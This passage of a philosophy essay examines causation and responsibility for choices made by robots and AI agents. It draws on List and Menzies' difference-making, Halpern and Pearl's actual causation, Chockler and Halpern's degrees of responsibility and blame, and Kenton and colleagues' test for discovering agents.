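Kim would answer that he means something stronger by causation, that a cause produces or generates its effect. A supporter might add that the charges in the memory send current to the motors, whereas the goal of reaching the library doesn't push anything. List and Menzies reply that nobody has explained production clearly. If production only means that the effect reliably follows, then a man's taking a contraceptive pill produces his not getting pregnant. This is a fair point, though Kim's supporter can say that we understand well enough how a current drives a motor. Difference-making is the more useful notion for finding out what to change so that the robot turns the other way.

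The second test also depends on which situations we count as nearest. If the nearest situation without the exact hardware state were one with a blank memory, the robot would not turn left, and the hardware state would pass the test. List and Menzies prove that a higher-level state and its realiser can both be causes if the effect would not occur whenever something else realised the higher-level state. So exclusion holds for only some systems.

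Engineers build computer memory chips to store the same bits despite small variations in charge, so the exact charges usually fail the second test. The bits themselves may pass it. If only one pattern of bits stands for the library, any change to the pattern changes the destination, so the pattern makes a difference just as the goal does. In a large neural network, where many patterns of activity might amount to the same goal, the goal is more likely to be the only difference-maker.

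Another objection is that the account requires too much precision. Suppose a drug cures anyone who takes at least 150 mg, and a patient takes exactly 150 mg and recovers. List and Menzies say that taking at least 150 mg caused the recovery, but taking exactly 150 mg did not, because 200 mg would have worked as well. This is an odd conclusion, and James Woodward, whose approach to causation they draw on, doesn't think causes have to match their effects this closely. But List and Menzies can drop this requirement and keep their answer to Kim, because that answer depends on the goal being a cause, not on the hardware state being excluded as one.

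### A higher level with its own laws

Ohmura, Carr and Kuniyoshi (2026), in *A Mathematical Formalization of Self-Determining Agency*, think counterfactual tests can't determine whether the choice or what lies behind it is the cause, because nobody can change a supervening state without also changing what it supervenes on. They look for a mechanism in which a change at the higher level comes before its effect at the lower one.

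They first describe when a higher level is idle. Let x be the lower-level state, such as the strengths of the connections in a network, and let X = b(x) be the higher-level state it fixes. Suppose that X seems to influence what happens next:

xₜ₊₁ = p(xₜ, Xₜ)

Since Xₜ is b(xₜ), we can substitute to get xₜ₊₁ = p(xₜ, b(xₜ)), which depends only on xₜ and no longer contains the higher-level term Xₜ.

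Their own model adds a sequence of indices, c, which specifies an equation that the higher-level functions should satisfy. The lower level adjusts itself to reduce the error in that equation, while c changes by a rule of its own:

- xₜ₊₁ = p(xₜ, error in the equation that c specifies)
- new c = P(old c)

For example, let X multiply a number by 3 and Y add 2 to it, and test them on the number 1. If c specifies that the order of X and Y should not matter, the two orders give 3 × (1 + 2) = 9 and 3 × 1 + 2 = 5. The error is 4, so the system adjusts the 3 or the 2. If c specifies instead that X and Y should give the same result, both give 3, so the error is zero and the system adjusts nothing. The lower-level numbers are the same in both cases, but the system behaves differently.

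Ohmura and colleagues identify the rule P with the "I" that starts an action. They say Kim confused the claim that physical events have physical causes with the claim that each level contains all its own causes.

The model neatly describes a system that can switch goals, but it has a weakness as an answer to Kim. Ohmura and colleagues say the system is physical, so the indices must be stored somewhere. If the lower-level state includes the memory cells that hold c, the substitution works again and eliminates the higher level as before. The model makes c independent by leaving its storage out of the lower-level state. Ohmura and colleagues also concede that it isn't fully clear how such a system would arrive at meaningful goals, or how anyone would intervene on the indices in a brain.

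### Actual causation

A choice can also compete with other causes at its own level. If two robots each brake hard enough to stop a train, neither choice is efficacious by itself, but it would be strange to say that neither robot had anything to do with the train stopping.

Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl's definition of actual causation deals with such cases. Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, state it in three conditions. Setting X to x is a cause of an outcome if:

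1. X did have the value x, and the outcome did occur.
2. There is some way of setting other variables under which changing X would have removed the outcome. In that same setting, leaving X at x keeps the outcome, even if we return any of the remaining variables to their actual values.
3. No smaller part of the cause would meet the second condition.

If the second robot hadn't braked, the train would have stopped only if the first one had. The first robot's braking is therefore a cause, and so is the second's.

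The clause about actual values handles cases in which one process produces the outcome before another can. Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's hits it first. Billy's rock would have shattered the bottle if she hadn't thrown. But his rock never hit the bottle, and if we hold that fact fixed and suppose that Suzy didn't throw, the bottle survives. So only Suzy's throw is a cause. This result depends on the model having variables for which rock hits. In a model with variables only for the throws and the bottle, both throws are causes.

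The definition still counts too many things as causes, including the cyclist's decision to ride through the park, where the accident with the delivery robot is concerned. *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (Halpern, 2014) reviews a refinement that considers what is normal or typical, since this is known to affect people's judgments about causes. Under such a definition, a robot's unusual short cut would presumably count for more than a cyclist's usual ride.

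### Degrees of responsibility

Chockler and Halpern measure how far an event was from being decisive. Let k be the smallest number of other variables we would have to change before the outcome depended on X alone. The degree of responsibility of X for the outcome is

1 / (k + 1)

and it is zero if X isn't a cause. In an election by simple majority, the winner's voters have these degrees:

| Result | Other votes to change | Degree of each winning voter |
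|---|---|---|
| 6–5 | 0 | 1 |
| 11–0 | 5 | 1/6 |
| 1,001–0 | 500 | 1/501 |

In a 6–5 vote, any one of the six could have reversed the result. In an 11–0 vote, five others must switch to make it 6–5 before a given voter becomes decisive. Each braking robot has a degree of responsibility of 1/2. Chockler (2016), in *Causality and Responsibility for Formal Verification and Beyond*, reports that the measure agrees, at least qualitatively, with how people allocate responsibility.

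The method doesn't require physical indeterminism. The exogenous variables might represent everything that led each person to vote as they did. The method takes their values as given, and together with the model's equations they determine every vote and the result. A voter in the 6–5 election still has a degree of 1, because we find the degree by intervening on the vote. A deterministic chess program's winning move also counts as a cause of the win, with a degree of 1 if changing that move alone would have lost the game, although it isn't an originating cause in Belnap's theory. Like McCarthy and Hayes's cut, the method doesn't address the consequence argument.

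Chockler and Halpern describe applications to software and hardware. If a system must meet a condition at least once and meets it in three of its states, each of those states has a degree of responsibility of 1/3 for meeting the requirement. Many low degrees may indicate redundant states or an incomplete specification. An engineer who wants a fault-tolerant system should make sure no component has a high degree of responsibility for the system working.

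The measure extends easily to several artificial agents acting together. Suppose one agent writes a faulty software update and three others review it, with two approvals needed for release. All three approve. Each approval has a degree of 1/2, because one other approval would have to change before it became decisive. Writing the update has a degree of 1.

Now suppose the reviewers are copies of one model, and a flaw in its training makes every copy miss the fault. If we add a variable for the flaw, its degree of responsibility is 1, since nobody would have approved without it. Each approval still has a degree of 1/2. So a cause behind several choices can be more responsible than any of them without reducing their responsibility.

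### When the mechanism adapts

These methods measure what an event contributed, but they don't identify which events are choices, so a brake that jams by accident can have a degree of 1. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) offers a test for choices, based on the idea that an agent would behave differently if its actions had different consequences. By this test, a rock that happens to block a pipe perfectly isn't an agent, because it wouldn't change size if the pipe were wider.

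Their example is a mouse in the middle of three squares. It goes left or right, and slips the opposite way a quarter of the time because of ice. The cheese is on the right 90% of the time and on the left otherwise. The mouse's chance of getting the cheese is

- going right: 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 70%
- going left: 0.75 × 0.1 + 0.25 × 0.9 = 30%

so it learns to go right. If the cheese is usually on the left instead, the figures swap and it learns to go left.

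Kenton and colleagues represent this in a mechanised causal graph. Besides the usual variables for the mouse's direction, its position and whether it gets the cheese, the graph has a mechanism variable for each of them, which specifies how that variable depends on its causes. The mechanism behind the mouse's direction is its policy. An experimenter can change another mechanism, let the mouse learn over many trials, and see whether the policy changes too. The direction is a decision if two things happen:

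1. The policy changes when the usual place of the cheese changes.
2. The policy stops responding to the cheese when the direction no longer affects where the mouse ends up.

The second result shows that the mouse was adapting for the sake of the consequences. Kenton and colleagues prove that their procedure identifies decisions correctly if some strong assumptions hold, including that agents always choose optimally.

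In Pearl's graphs, an act is open when the modeller leaves out its causes. This test does almost the opposite, counting an act as a decision because something influences the mechanism behind it. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, who develop the same approach, say that a decision needn't be free from causal influence or impossible to predict, as long as there is some sense in which it could go either way.

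The test sometimes places the decision further back than we would expect. If somebody rewires a heater so that it cools the room, the thermostat behaves as before and fails the test. But its designers would have built it differently had they known about the rewiring, so the thermostat together with the process that created it passes. Kenton and colleagues draw the same distinction in reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards. The training process is an agent, but the policy it produces generally isn't, because the policy no longer adapts.

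That verdict is less certain for systems that adapt without retraining. MacDermott and colleagues note that language models can learn some things from a prompt. If a robot run by a language model reads that the park is now full of cyclists and takes the road instead, its route seems to pass the test even though nobody has changed its weights. A commenter on the forum version of *Discovering Agents* raises a related problem for the graphs, objecting that there is no clear boundary between mechanisms and ordinary variables, since an agent that reflects on its policy can change it in response to a single event.

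### Free in one graph and caused in another

Whether a variable counts as a decision also depends on what else is in the graph. Kenton and colleagues give the example of a designer who draws a blueprint for a thermometer. The blueprint determines the thermometer, and the thermometer determines whether the readings are correct. Three modellers can classify the same thermometer in three ways:

| Variables in the graph | What the thermometer is |
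|---|---|
| Blueprint, thermometer, correctness | An ordinary effect of the blueprint |
| Thermometer, correctness | A decision aimed at correct readings |
| Blueprint, thermometer | The goal of the blueprint |

In the first graph, changing the temperature scale would lead to a different blueprint, so the blueprint is the decision. The second graph has no blueprint, and the same change leads to a different thermometer, so the thermometer is the decision. The graphs don't contradict each other, because the mechanism behind the thermometer is the way people build thermometers from blueprints in the first graph, but includes the designer's work in the second.

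A trained robot's output, such as its delivery route, can change status in the same way. If a graph includes the training process and the robot's policy is frozen, the route is an ordinary effect of a decision made in training. If the graph leaves training out, the route may appear as a decision aimed at fast delivery. A company that prefers the second graph when something goes wrong is leaving out the part that adapts, even though nothing it has said is false.

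The number of agents can also vary with the graph's level of detail. In a common design for learning systems, an "actor" takes the action that a "critic" rates most highly, and the critic learns to predict rewards. This system can be accurately modelled either by a detailed graph containing two agents with different goals or by a coarser graph containing a single agent that seeks reward.

### Sharing responsibility with designers and users

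In a variant of the park example, the robot can reroute when it learns of a danger, so its route counts as a decision. It took the park only because its designers had left out a rule against parks and a user had marked the delivery as urgent. The accident would not have happened if the designers had included the rule, if the user had not marked the delivery as urgent, or if the robot had chosen another route. The omission, the request and the choice each have a degree of responsibility of 1.

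These degrees are not shares of a fixed total, so showing that the robot chose the route doesn't reduce the designers' degree, and the robot's degree is no lower because the designers made that choice likely.

Chockler and Halpern's degree of blame distinguishes the parties better, because it depends on what each could expect. It is the average degree of responsibility across the situations an agent considered possible beforehand, weighted by their probabilities. Suppose one rifle in a firing squad of ten has a live bullet, but nobody knows which. The marksman who fires it has a degree of responsibility of 1 and the others have 0, but all ten have a degree of blame of 1/10. If the robot's designers thought there was a 2% chance that leaving out the rule would lead to an accident like this, their degree of blame is 0.02. If proper testing would have shown that the chance was 40%, a lawyer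 could argue that it should be 0.4, since the degree of blame can also be based on what somebody should have known.

We could calculate a degree of blame for the robot too, from its own estimate of the danger. This would not be moral blame, because Chockler and Halpern deliberately leave out intentions and the available alternatives, which both seem necessary for moral judgments. To deserve moral blame, the robot would also need the capacity for moral thought that List requires.

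The philosopher Sven Nyholm, whom List discusses, thinks we should see such machines as collaborators whose work humans start, supervise and manage. List replies that a system can still make choices while carrying out a task that somebody else started. They can both be right about the delivery, since the user's request started it and the robot picked the route. However, Kenton and colleagues' procedure for telling such partners apart fails when a human and a robot have exactly the same goal, because it wrongly treats all their decisions as those of one agent.

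If the robot can't bear moral responsibility, its share doesn't have to pass to a human. The designers and the user are already causally responsible themselves, and how much blame they deserve depends on what they knew, what they should have found out and what else they could have done.
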